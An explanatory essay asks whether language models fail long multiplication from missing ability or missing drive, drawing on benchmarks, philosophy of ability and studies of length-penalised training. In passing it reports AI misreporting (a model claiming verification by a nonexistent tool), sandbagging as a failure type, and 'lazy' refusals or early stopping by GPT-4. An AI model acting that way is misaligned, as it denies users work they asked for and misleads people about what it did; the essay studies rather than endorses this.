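# Why language models fail long mechanical tasks: missing ability or missing drive

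## What happens when a model is asked to multiply large numbers

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many models can explain long multiplication, the school method of multiplying digit by digit, carrying, shifting each row and adding the rows, yet have given wrong answers when asked to multiply two large integers. One explanation is that the model lacks the ability to carry out such a long procedure without a mistake. The other is that it could do the work but lacks the drive, meaning only a disposition to take all the steps a task needs, and so uses an estimate or a trick instead. The same question arises with other long mechanical tasks, such as chains of simple sums and the Tower of Hanoi, a game of moving discs between pegs.

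An exchange on an internet forum in February 2025 illustrates both explanations. One side argued that a system trained on the whole of human literature that still can't multiply past 13 digits has no understanding of what a multiplication algorithm is. A commenter tested this by asking o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, to explain a basic multiplication algorithm and carry it out on 13-digit numbers. Its first reply included a remark that doing all the shifts and multiplications would take a long time, followed by a wrong product. The commenter told the model to follow the algorithm anyway, however time-consuming, and this time the product was right.

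The commenter suggested two explanations for the first reply. The model may have overrated its estimate, which would be a failure of introspection, or it may not have cared enough about giving an exact answer. Another participant reported the same behaviour from R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and blamed the training. This participant argued that a model trained on clever mathematical puzzles looks for shortcuts because brute force is usually the wrong approach to a puzzle.

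This exchange is an anecdote. A model that gets such products right half the time, regardless of its instructions, would give a wrong answer followed by a right one in a quarter of trials. Whether a firmer instruction can prove ability at all is a separate question. The exchange is still useful because it reduces the choice between missing ability and missing drive to one model, one kind of task, one failure and one success.

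Before that thread, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made the case for missing understanding in *Math is hard*. He discussed MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got about 85% of five-digit products right and did worse as the numbers grew, whereas a pocket calculator would get them all right. Marcus concluded that the model generalises from similar examples and never learns the algorithm. That may be true of MathGLM, but a decline with length is weak evidence for it. A system that follows the right algorithm but sometimes slips will also do worse on longer numbers, as people do, because it has more chances to slip. Math with Bad Drawings' *I can't multiply 2573 by 389* (2022) describes a mathematics department that failed all four attempts at long multiplication, and nobody would infer that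 its members don't know what multiplication is.

### From tokens to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. At each step, it uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Meta's Llama 3 represents a whole number of up to three digits as a single token, while Alibaba's Qwen models take each digit separately (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026, *Close enough?*). Either way, the model writes the product from left to right, but in long multiplication the leftmost digit is settled last because carries move from right to left.

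A model that has to answer at once must produce the leading digits before it has written down any working, which is roughly why immediate answers fail on larger numbers. Written steps, also called chain of thought, are intermediate work that the model puts into text before its answer. They give the model more rounds of computation and leave each partial result on the page, where later rounds can read it. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, gives a small example using products of a two-digit and a three-digit number. It reports one right answer out of three with the bare question, and three out of three when the prompt included the needed skills and a worked example. This kind of help used to fail once the numbers got a little larger. In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023), a blogger who signs as Bob gave GPT-4 a full table of one-digit products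 and rules for splitting numbers up, and got it to multiply three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones.

A reasoning model writes out its steps without such coaching because its developer has trained it to work in text before it answers. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that turn out well. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* identifies this training as the key to o1, the OpenAI model that made the approach widely known in 2024.

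The token budget is the maximum amount of text a model may produce on a problem, and it differs enormously between experiments. Bolton and colleagues allowed 10 new tokens, which is only enough for an answer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a study of addition and multiplication with one to ten digits, allowed 10,240. The average length of an attempt in that study ranged from 115 tokens, for one-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to the full 10,240. Where the average equaled the cap, practically every attempt at that kind of problem was cut off unfinished, so these failures do not show what the model would have done with a larger budget.

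When a model multiplies two numbers, it may answer at once, work in writing, or pass the numbers to a calculator or a piece of code. Bolton and colleagues note that the models in commercial products often use a calculator or code for larger calculations. A right answer then shows that the model uses these tools when appropriate, but doesn't show whether it could have carried out the procedure itself. The dispute over ability and drive concerns only the cases where the model works without these tools.

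The three situations are easy to confuse. A developer can move the same model most of the way from the second to the first by changing a setting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes a "minimal" value for reasoning effort, which returns answers faster, without extensive reasoning first. The model's own account of how it reached an answer is also unreliable. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check of many models, S. Anand (posting as sanand0, 2025) found that DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had verified a product with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist.

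### The size of the task

Long multiplication of 234 × 567 starts by multiplying 234 by 7. Seven times 4 is 28, which gives an 8 and a carry of 2. Seven times 3 is 21, plus the carried 2 makes 23, which gives a 3 and another carry of 2. Seven times 2 is 14, plus the carried 2 makes 16. The first row is 1638.

The next digit is 6. Six times 4 is 24, which gives a 4 and a carry of 2. Six times 3 is 18, plus 2 makes 20, which gives a 0 and a carry of 2. Six times 2 is 12, plus 2 makes 14. The result is 1404, and since the 6 stands for sixty, the row shifts one place to become 14040.

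The last digit to multiply by is 5. Five times 4 is 20, so we write 0 and carry 2. Five times 3 is 15, plus 2 makes 17, so we write 7 and carry 1. Five times 2 is 10, plus 1 makes 11. That gives 1170, which becomes 117000 when shifted two places.

```
      234
    × 567
   ------
     1638    (7 × 234)
    14040    (60 × 234)
   117000    (500 × 234)
   ------
   132678
```

The first two rows add up to 15678, and the third brings the total to 132678.

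Each step of long multiplication is easy, but there are a fair number of them. The exact number depends on what counts as a step. The count here includes every product of two single digits, even when one is zero, every addition of a carry within a row, and every column in which two digits meet as the rows are added one after another. It excludes the carries in that final sum. Multiplying two numbers of *n* digits each takes *n*² digit products. Each of the *n* rows needs up to *n* − 1 carry additions, because its first product receives no carry. Adding the rows together takes *n* − 1 further additions, each with up to *n* columns. The total is at most *n*² + 2*n*(*n* − 1), or 3*n*² − 2*n*.

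| Digits in each number | Digit products | Additions (at most) | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| 9 | 81 | 144 | 225 |
| 13 | 169 | 312 | 481 |

Other counting conventions change the middle column slightly. Math with Bad Drawings counts 12 multiplications and 15 additions for a four-digit number times a three-digit one, where the rule above gives 12 and 17. The number of digit products doesn't depend on the convention. It grows with the square of the length, so the 13-digit numbers in the forum exchange require 169. If a model spends ten to twenty tokens on each of the 481 steps (a guess, since some models write far more tersely than others), the whole calculation would take about 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. The upper estimate would only just fit into the 10,240-token budget above.

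One slip in any of those steps is usually enough to make the product wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, which was told to multiply 62 by 79 with the standard algorithm. It wrote both rows correctly, 558 and 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. The model went through every step and got one digit of the sum wrong. The o3-mini reply that complained about the time the work would take is a different kind of failure, but an accuracy score alone counts the two the same way.

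### Scores up to 2026

Early findings on how poorly language models multiply are out of date. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Dziri and colleagues that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59% on three-digit multiplication to 4% on four-digit multiplication. In November 2024, Yuntian Deng of the University of Waterloo said in the AIhub interview *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* that GPT-4o struggled even with four digits, but o1 struggled mainly beyond nine. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (February 2026) still lists multiplication among the fundamental failures, based largely on studies from 2023 and 2024.

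Anand's more recent check consists of seven products, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and each model tries each product five times. In the update of 15 June 2026, three models got all 35 right: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.3. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10. In the first round, in May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models had solved six of the seven products, and no model had solved the largest.

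That last comparison is less reliable than it looks. Anand used JavaScript, which cannot store the product of the two nine-digit numbers exactly as an ordinary number, and the 2025 answer key held a rounded value. The first round may therefore have marked a correct answer wrong. Anand has since corrected the key but did not rerun the older models. Five tries is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 55% on the largest product would get all five right about one time in twenty. The nine-digit problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, also has such a conspicuous pattern that its answer may well appear in the training text. Anand calls the exercise informal and does not say whether the models had tools switched off.

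Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) ran a larger test in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, posing each of 10,000 generated problems as text, as an image and, where possible, as sound. They list tool use as future work, which suggests that the models had no tools. They measure a problem's difficulty, or load, by multiplying the total number of digits in the two factors by the number of those digits that are not zero. For two *n*-digit numbers without zeros, the load is 4*n*², four times the number of digit products. On problems typed as numerals, the fitted curves fall to 50% correct at a load of about 69 for GPT-5.4 and 70 for Grok 4.20, which both correspond to numbers of just over four digits. The curve for GPT-4o, a much older model, reaches 50% at 53, or between three and four digits.

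These results seem to conflict with Anand's. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, got 30 of Anand's 35 products right. Fifteen of the 35 tries involve numbers of six digits or more, so even if all five misses were among them, the small model got ten of the fifteen right. Those problems are well past the length at which Balter and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 fails half the time. A difference in ability can hardly explain this, since the smaller model would have to be better at multiplication. The conditions probably differed instead. One set of runs may have given the model more room to write out its steps, or allowed it to use a tool.

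Results from a third model in the study by Balter and colleagues suggest that writing out steps helps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, which is five digits by five, so the researchers had to extend the range to find its limit. It began making mistakes near a load of 360, on problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, and took over an hour on a set of problems that the others finished in minutes. Gemini wrote the most and was the most accurate, but it is also a different model, so the comparison cannot show whether the extra writing made it more accurate.

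Neither test reaches the 13 digits of the forum exchange. Patil and colleagues go up to 15 digits, using mostly older models that were told to solve each problem step by step. But they count an answer as correct if it is within half a percent of the true value. A model could therefore pass by rounding both factors to four digits and multiplying those, which is the kind of shortcut the o3-mini anecdote describes.

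## What it means for a model to be able to carry out a procedure

A model that passes a test by rounding has not carried out long multiplication. Saying that a model "can" carry it out could mean any of four things. The model may be able to state the algorithm, do any single step on its own, complete the whole chain of steps once, or complete the chain reliably on nearly every problem of a given length.

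A model can be good at single steps and able to complete a whole procedure, yet still be very unreliable at it. For example, a 13-digit product takes up to 481 steps. A model that gets 99% of single steps right would complete all 481 correctly less than 1% of the time if its errors were independent, though it would probably succeed at least once in 200 tries.

Philosophers disagree about whether being able to state an algorithm has anything to do with being able to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two views. Gilbert Ryle held that someone knows how to do a thing if and only if they are able to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that knowing how to do a thing is knowing the fact that a certain way of acting is a way to do it. The forum argument that a model failing at 13 digits has no understanding of multiplication fits Ryle's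 view. It doesn't follow on Stanley and Williamson's view, because a model could know the fact and still fail to act on it.

### Explaining long multiplication and doing it

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, tried to measure this gap in Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The problems were to multiply two 5-digit or two 10-digit numbers, with about 20 problems of each size per model. In one condition, the models had to calculate the answer without breaking the problem up. In another, they only had to write instructions for breaking it up. All three wrote these instructions well for 5-digit numbers. For 10-digit numbers, Claude and Gemini still made no mistakes in the breakdown, while GPT-4o got 65% of its parts right.

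In the most important condition, Zhang supplied the procedure and forbade tools and self-correction. The sample prompt asks for 93810 × 24592. It splits the second number into 2 + 90 + 500 + 4000 + 20000 and lists the five partial products, so the model only has to fill in the value of each product, their sum, and the final answer.

| Model | 5 digits, direct | 5 digits, procedure supplied | Partial products right | 10 digits, procedure supplied | Partial products right |
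|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1 of 20 | 95–100% | 0 of 21 | 76–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 19 of 20 | 95–100% | 0 of 20 | 95–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5% | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0 of 20 | 95–100% |

No model got a single 10-digit product right by direct calculation either. Zhang takes all this as evidence of a flaw in the architecture that keeps models from reliably executing procedures they can explain, and argues that neither larger models nor better prompts will remove it.

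The 5-digit results fit that conclusion badly. Claude went from about one right answer in ten to 20 out of 20 once it had the rows to fill in, which looks a lot like executing a procedure. Accuracy did collapse at 10 digits, but nearly all of the collapse happened in the final sum. By the count used earlier for long multiplication, each row of a 10-digit product takes up to 19 elementary steps, and adding the ten rows takes up to 90. Zhang describes the design as including column-wise addition, but the sample prompt has only a single line for the sum, with no columns. If the 10-digit prompts had the same layout, the models had a detailed procedure for the rows and almost none for adding them, which was the largest remaining piece of work. A prompt that had the models add the rows one at a time would have been a fairer test of whether they can follow a procedure.

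Zero out of 20 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The scores therefore rule out reliable 10-digit multiplication under these conditions, but the models might still complete the chain occasionally.

When Zhang gave GPT-4o all 20 problems together, it repeatedly failed to finish the set. With five at a time, it often gave final answers without the intermediate steps, so Zhang had to present the problems one by one to get the working. Zhang classes this as a processing limitation, but the same behaviour would also be expected from a model that lacks the drive to write everything out, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

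### Competence and performance

Linguists have faced a similar problem. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion, with limited memory and many distractions. English grammar allows clauses to nest without limit. Speakers lose track after two or three levels, but linguists don't usually conclude that their grammar stops there. The mathematics department that failed all four attempts at long multiplication is a similar case.

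Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applies the distinction to machines. When a machine fails in a way that people don't, the failure may come from a deep difference in capacity or from something superficial.

Some superficial failures come from what developmental psychologists call task demands, which are challenges in a test unrelated to the capacity it is meant to measure, such as a confusing question put to a young child. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in openly available models by testing one capacity in two ways. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. The model had to produce the answer in the demanding version, while in the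 easier version Hu and Frank only checked whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

The more demanding tests gave lower scores on analogies, trick questions, word prediction and judgments of grammar. The gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. The same low score may therefore underestimate a small model's ability more than a large model's.

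It is less clear how far this excuses failures at multiplication. Hu and Frank distinguish a task's difficulty from its demands. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers increase the difficulty, while word problems and pictures change the demands. By this distinction, the 481 steps of a 13-digit product count as difficulty, so a model that loses its place at step 300 has failed at what the test measures. Balter and colleagues did add a demand when they posed the problem as an image or a sound recording.

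Reducing the demands of a test can also remove the need to carry out the procedure being tested. Suppose a model only has to choose between 132,678 and 132,671 as the product of 234 and 567. Four times seven is 28, so the answer must end in 8. The model can choose correctly after multiplying one pair of digits, while the full calculation requires multiplying nine pairs.

The distinction is easy to abuse, since anyone who believes a model has an ability can blame any failure on performance. To support that explanation, they have to identify the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then answers correctly.

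### Success if the model tried

A lack of drive can be one such obstacle, and the conditional analysis, a philosophical definition of ability, deals with it directly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, an agent has the ability to do A if and only if it would do A if it tried. A failure therefore doesn't count against the ability if the agent didn't try.

If a model makes a real attempt at a fraction *a* of the problems, gets a fraction *r* of those right, and gets all the others wrong, its score is *a* × *r*. A model could score 50% by always attempting the calculation and getting it right half the time, or by attempting it half the time and always getting it right. Only *r* bears on ability in the conditional sense, but a benchmark normally reports *a* × *r*.

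Some measurement models borrowed from educational testing have the same limitation. *Position* (2025), a paper on why AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, describes a family of these models in which a test-taker either has or lacks each skill. The problem 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires addition and subtraction. A test-taker with the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of slipping. One without them answers correctly with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess. For an exact 13-digit product, *g* is practically zero, so a right answer is informative. A wrong answer is less informative because the formula treats a language model that has the required skills but returns an estimate the same as one that slipped.

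Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to language models. They leave open whether a model is an agent, so they need a notion of trying that assumes very little. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of picking tokens, its output reliably succeeds at X across problems whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output.

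Their behavioural test for whether an output aims at X is that the output should change when the problem changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. In their example, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but the model would presumably also answer 57 to 24 + 34. It gave that answer because it was following the instruction, so the reply is not evidence that it can add.

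The same test catches some shortcuts in multiplication. Changing 234 × 567 to 234 × 568 raises the product from 132,678 to 132,912, so a model that answers "about 130,000" both times isn't trying to find the exact product. A model that finds the first product by subtracting 234 × 33 from 234 × 600 would pass, because that method always gives the right answer. It is trying to multiply, and succeeding, without trying to carry out long multiplication. To tell which procedure a model is using, we have to look at its working as well as its answer. Harding and Sharadin allow for this, since on their account a test of success may also apply to what happens inside the model.

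### When the agent can't try

Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised the standard objection to the conditional analysis in the 1960s. Consider the case of a woman with a severe phobia of snakes. Her hands work, and she would succeed in picking up the snake in front of her if she tried, but her phobia makes it impossible for her to try. The conditional is true of her, yet it seems wrong to say that she can pick up the snake.

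Harding and Sharadin consider a parallel case, a model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt produces an attempt at it. Most people would say that the training removed the ability. It may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, although Harding and Sharadin doubt that this conditional has a definite truth value when "trying" has so little meaning for the model.

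In a multiplication version, training would favour shortcuts so strongly that no prompt could get the model to write out all 481 steps. Then *a* would be zero, and *r* would be undefined because there would be no attempts to measure. If the model completely lacks the drive to carry out the procedure, its behaviour can't show whether it has the ability.

One reply, from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan in 2017, adds an intermediate action to the definition. An agent can do A if some action is practically available to her such that, if she tried to do that, she would normally do A. The phobic woman fails this condition if no action available to her would lead to her holding the snake. The amendment also helps with the opposite case, a dancer who gets nervous and flails whenever she tries to dance. She can dance if she would dance well by trying to follow the music. A model that estimates when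 asked for a product, but gets it right when asked to fill in a list of partial products, would be in the dancer's position.

This definition may be circular, because "available" seems to mean much the same as what the agent is able to do. For models, Harding and Sharadin avoid the circularity by measuring an action's availability as the probability that the model produces text that counts as doing it. Availability is then a matter of degree, and someone still has to choose the cut-off. For example, long multiplication is barely available to a model that writes out the full working in one reply out of a thousand.

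Other philosophers treat an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass packed in bubble wrap is still fragile, even though it won't break if someone drops it. On this view, the phobia can mask the woman's ability without destroying it. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this approach inherits some problems of the conditional analysis. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*, nonetheless defend their own conditional account as part of a theory of free will.

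Much of this dispute becomes less pressing once we distinguish general ability from specific ability, which is the ability to do something on a particular occasion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the general one. The woman with the phobia lacks the specific ability to pick up this snake now, but whether she has the general ability remains open.

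A model limited to ten tokens is much like the tennis player without a racquet. Harding and Sharadin similarly distinguish a model's generic ability from its ability in a particular deployment, where the operator may have fixed the settings. To compare ability with drive, then, it is useful to define ability as what a model would reliably achieve if it attempted the task under stated conditions. Claims about ability need to include those conditions because changing them can change whether the model can do the task.

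### Four borderline cases

A model that multiplies two 13-digit numbers correctly once in 32 attempts has very likely completed the calculation once, provided it had no tools and the answer wasn't in its training text. One success usually proves little, since even a model that picks every token at random, an example Harding and Sharadin use, has some chance of producing any correct answer. But this product has 25 or 26 digits, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The model's reliability is still uncertain, because one success in 32 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 16%. A user would also need a way to tell the right answer from the 31 wrong ones.

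We can't judge whether a model is able to carry out a procedure from its score alone. Suppose a model multiplies correctly in one of 32 replies. If the 31 failures were quick estimates and only the correct reply showed its working, the model might be an excellent multiplier with very little drive. Harding and Sharadin discard outputs that don't count as attempts before they calculate a success rate, so this model's rate would be one out of one. If all 32 replies were full calculations and 31 contained a slip, the rate would stay at one in 32, and the model would be a poor multiplier. A leaderboard would rank the two models equally. One attempt is weak evidence, though, and Harding and Sharadin themselves warn against claims that rest on a narrow range of attempts.

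The second case is a model that gets products right only after further training. Strictly speaking, Harding and Sharadin would say that a new model has the ability, because they see no difference in kind between adjusting a model and training a new one from its parameters. But they accept that if very little training is enough, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Training then serves as elicitation, meaning any method of getting a model to show an ability it has. What counts as very little training, and whether that training taught the procedure, depend on the experiment.

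A model that is right only when told to persist, like o3-mini in the forum exchange, looks like the clearest case of missing drive. Harding and Sharadin treat the extra instruction as another background condition, and on their view a model needs only one suitable set of conditions to have an ability. If o3-mini reliably multiplied 13-digit numbers when told to follow the algorithm, it had the ability all along, though it would still lack the specific ability when a user doesn't think to add the instruction. The forum exchange contains only one success, which is not enough to show that o3-mini is reliable.

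The effect of the instruction is less clear. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting a few solved examples into a prompt makes a model more likely to attempt the intended task, whereas asking for a chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed. An instruction to carry out every step could do both. It may raise *a* by getting the model to attempt the calculation instead of estimating the answer, and it may raise *r* because a longer written calculation goes wrong less often than a compressed one. Only a rise in *a* would be evidence of missing drive.

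A prompt can also give too much help. If it contained the product, the model could copy it, and Harding and Sharadin would exclude the result because copying explains it better than multiplying does. Zhang's prompts give far less help than that, but they do provide a plan that the model would otherwise have to make itself.

Finally, a model may get the right answer only when it can run code. A model with a code interpreter can multiply, and someone who only needs the answer has little reason to ask for more. Zhang reports that the three models used tools on their own when the prompt didn't forbid it, and then got perfect scores. Whether this counts as the model's ability depends partly on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin normally treat the surrounding software as a background condition, but treat it as part of the model if every evaluation includes it. Either way, the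 network itself hasn't carried out long multiplication, and a line of code that multiplies two numbers doesn't state the algorithm.

A claim that a model can multiply is not very informative unless it includes a success rate and what help the model was allowed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored perfectly on Zhang's 5-digit products, but that score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86% and depended on having the partial products laid out.

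## What it means for a model to lack the drive

Drive is a model's disposition to take the steps a task needs. It concerns the problems on which the model did something quicker instead of making a real attempt. A success rate that counts only real attempts leaves those problems out.

One way to estimate a model's drive is to pose many products of the same length, leave plenty of room for the working, and measure the share of replies in which the model makes a real attempt at the procedure. That share is *a* in the formula *a* × *r*, and it may well depend on length. A model might work through all 21 steps of a three-digit product every time and almost never start on the 481 steps of a 13-digit one, so a claim about drive, like a claim about ability, should state the conditions it applies to. Token counts are only a rough substitute for this measure, because a model can spend 5,000 tokens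 looking for a pattern in the digits without taking the steps.

This definition of drive does not assume that the model has feelings. A model could have little drive because its training rewarded short answers, because long calculations are rare in the text it learned from, or because it has something that could fairly be called a wish to avoid work.

### Six kinds of apparent laziness

Suppose a user asks a model for 234 × 567 and doesn't get the exact product, 132,678. Current models rarely fail on numbers this small, but they can fail in the same ways on longer ones.

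| What the model does | Example | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | Recommends a calculator because the working would be long | Drive |
| Stops early | Writes the rows 1638 and 14040, then leaves the last row and the sum to the user | Drive |
| Takes a shortcut | Multiplies 230 by 570 and gives 131,100 as the product | Usually drive |
| Reads the request as one for an estimate | Answers "roughly 133,000" | Interpretation |
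| Treats the task as impossible | Replies that no language model can multiply three-digit numbers | Belief |
| Fails on purpose | Works out 132,678, then answers 132,578 | Neither |

Declining a task, stopping early or taking a shortcut counts as giving up only if the model still has tokens left. Hitting the token limit partway through a task is a different problem.

Shortcuts are the hardest failures to classify. The forum commenter suggested, among other explanations, that o3-mini gave a wrong product because it overrated its estimate. A language model can be said to believe something if its replies treat it as true however the user words the question. If o3-mini treated its estimate as exact, its belief was wrong and it had no reason to take more steps. It failed for lack of drive if it treated the estimate as inexact and returned it anyway.

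A model that answers "roughly 133,000" may have taken the question as a request for an estimate and done every step an estimate needs. Someone planning a stadium with 234 rows of 567 seats, for example, may only want a round figure. Researchers can test for this by asking for all six digits. If the model then shows the full working, it misread the first request. The clarification shouldn't encourage the model to work hard, because that could also raise its drive, and the full working would then fit either explanation.

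A model that is unwilling to do a task and one that believes the task is impossible can give the same reply. The reason a model gives is weak evidence of which is true, because models' accounts of their own workings are unreliable. This applies even when a model calls the work tedious, as some have with the Tower of Hanoi. False beliefs about what it can do may also make a model give up sooner, so such beliefs can cause low drive.

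Failing on purpose, or sandbagging, doesn't always save work, because a model may have to find the right answer to be sure of avoiding it. A model that completes every step of a calculation and then changes a digit doesn't lack drive in the sense used here.

### The complaints about GPT-4

In late 2023, it became common for ChatGPT users to call GPT-4 "lazy". Matsakis (2023), in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?*, reported that entrepreneurs and technology executives were getting refusals, or instructions for doing the task themselves. One user, whose post Digital Trends reprinted, complained that the model had declined to convert a file, calling it too long, and had stopped a table after the first three lines.

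OpenAI (2023) replied on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, the company thought any difference might be subtle and affect only some prompts. Fortune (2024) reported in February that OpenAI had updated the software and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy".

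These complaints are weak evidence that GPT-4 had changed. Users were not comparing its replies to the same prompts over time, and a story about a lazy chatbot makes people notice short replies they would otherwise have ignored. A refusal to convert a file may also reflect a real limit of the product. A December remark by Altman, quoted in Fortune, is more useful. He said that different training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different refusal behaviour. If so, a model could come out of training less willing to do long tasks without anyone intending it.

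### How training could lower effort

Training begins with human text, and people rarely write out long calculations in full. A textbook works through one short multiplication and leaves the rest as exercises. A published proof skips the routine algebra. A model that learns to predict such text will learn that a short explanation and a result usually follow a hard calculation, and that 481 lines of working almost never do. This mechanism is plausible, but testing it would require comparing models trained on different text.

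Later training can add to the effect. If the people or programs that grade replies favour brief ones, training will make replies that leave out the working more likely. Developers also have a financial reason to keep reasoning short, since they pay for the computing time each token uses.

Some developers build that preference into reinforcement learning with a length penalty. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard form, in which a correct answer of *l* tokens earns a reward of 1 − γ*l*, and a wrong answer earns 0. The factor γ is small so that correctness still matters most.

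Suppose γ is 0.00005, a figure chosen only for illustration. A correct answer then earns 0.5 if it takes 10,000 tokens and 0.975 if it takes 500. A 500-token shortcut that works 60% of the time earns 0.585 on average. This is more than the long method earns even if it never fails, so training will favour the shortcut.

Even with a length penalty, a model that practised on 13-digit products would have no reason to estimate them, because an estimate of an exact product is almost always wrong and earns no reward. The risk comes from practising on other problems, such as the clever puzzles that the forum participant blamed for R1's workarounds. If such practice leaves a habit of looking for shortcuts, a length penalty would strengthen that habit.

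A different reward scheme can favour guessing directly. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), the accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer that exceeds the maximum length. The researchers had a good reason for this, since about 10% of their model's outputs had been running on with excessive repetition. But consider a long product on which the full procedure finishes correctly with probability *p* and otherwise runs over the limit. Its average reward is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. A quick wrong answer earns 0, so whenever *p* is below one half, a guess earns more than an honest attempt. (The scheme also has a separate reward for shorter correct answers, which this calculation leaves out.)

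*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested length penalties on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Penalizing the length of the whole answer shortened the model's reasoning by more than 56% on average. Applying the same penalty to every step severely lowered its scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The paper's own method, which varies the penalty from step to step, shortened the average reasoning from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens with no loss of accuracy.

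Training can therefore greatly change how much a model writes. Shorter answers show less drive if the model left out steps the task needed, but not if it only stopped checking the same result three times. The fall in AIME scores suggests that the fixed penalty removed steps that mattered. *Think Dense, Not Long* likewise finds that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often lowers performance.

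A penalty can be designed to avoid this. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) used one intended to shorten answers to easy questions while still allowing long answers to hard ones. After training on school word problems, the models gave shorter answers to easy and medium questions with almost the same accuracy. On AIME problems, their answers became only slightly shorter and their accuracy rose. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters.

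All of these tests used mathematical problems that reward insight. A model can cut much less from long multiplication, because the school method requires every digit product however concisely the model writes. A penalty that is harmless on competition problems could do more harm on long multiplication, which these tests didn't include.

### Experiments on task preferences

The most direct evidence on tedious work comes from experiments that let a model choose what to do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The model had to name one and then do it. The longer version always had twice as many items, and for most tasks the pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. Three tasks were tedious: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals.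 The other three were creative: crossword clues, joke expansions of acronyms and metaphors. Each model made 900 choices.

A model that just prefers less work would choose the shorter version of every task. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much more often a model chose the shorter version of tedious tasks than of creative ones at comparable output lengths. Most models showed this gap, and it was larger in more capable ones. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between the gap and a general index of capability was 0.83. Among the nine that ran without reasoning, it was 0.58, which could be chance with so few models. In the reasoning models, part of the gap came from choosing the longer version of creative tasks, so the gap doesn't measure aversion to tedious work alone.

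Temperature conversion is repetitive arithmetic, so this experiment is relevant to multiplication. But the tedious tasks also have right and wrong answers, unlike creative ones such as writing metaphors. A list of 160 conversions has twice as many chances for error as a list of 80, so a model whose training rewarded correct answers might choose the shorter list to avoid mistakes rather than tedium. Adding a task that is tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying a list, could separate the two explanations.

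Choosing the shorter list isn't a failure of drive, because the prompt allowed either list and a model that converted 80 temperatures did everything the user asked. For multiplication, a lack of drive would mean skimping on tedious work that the model has to do, and the experiment only shows which work models choose when they are free to choose.

*Social Priors* (October 2026) reuses the forced choice with 30 tedious and 30 creative tasks, and calls tedium the largest known preference in this literature. It also varies who benefits from the work, and in one version no one will read the result. The option of doing neither task is especially useful because it can distinguish a task that a model ranks second from one it would rather not do at all.

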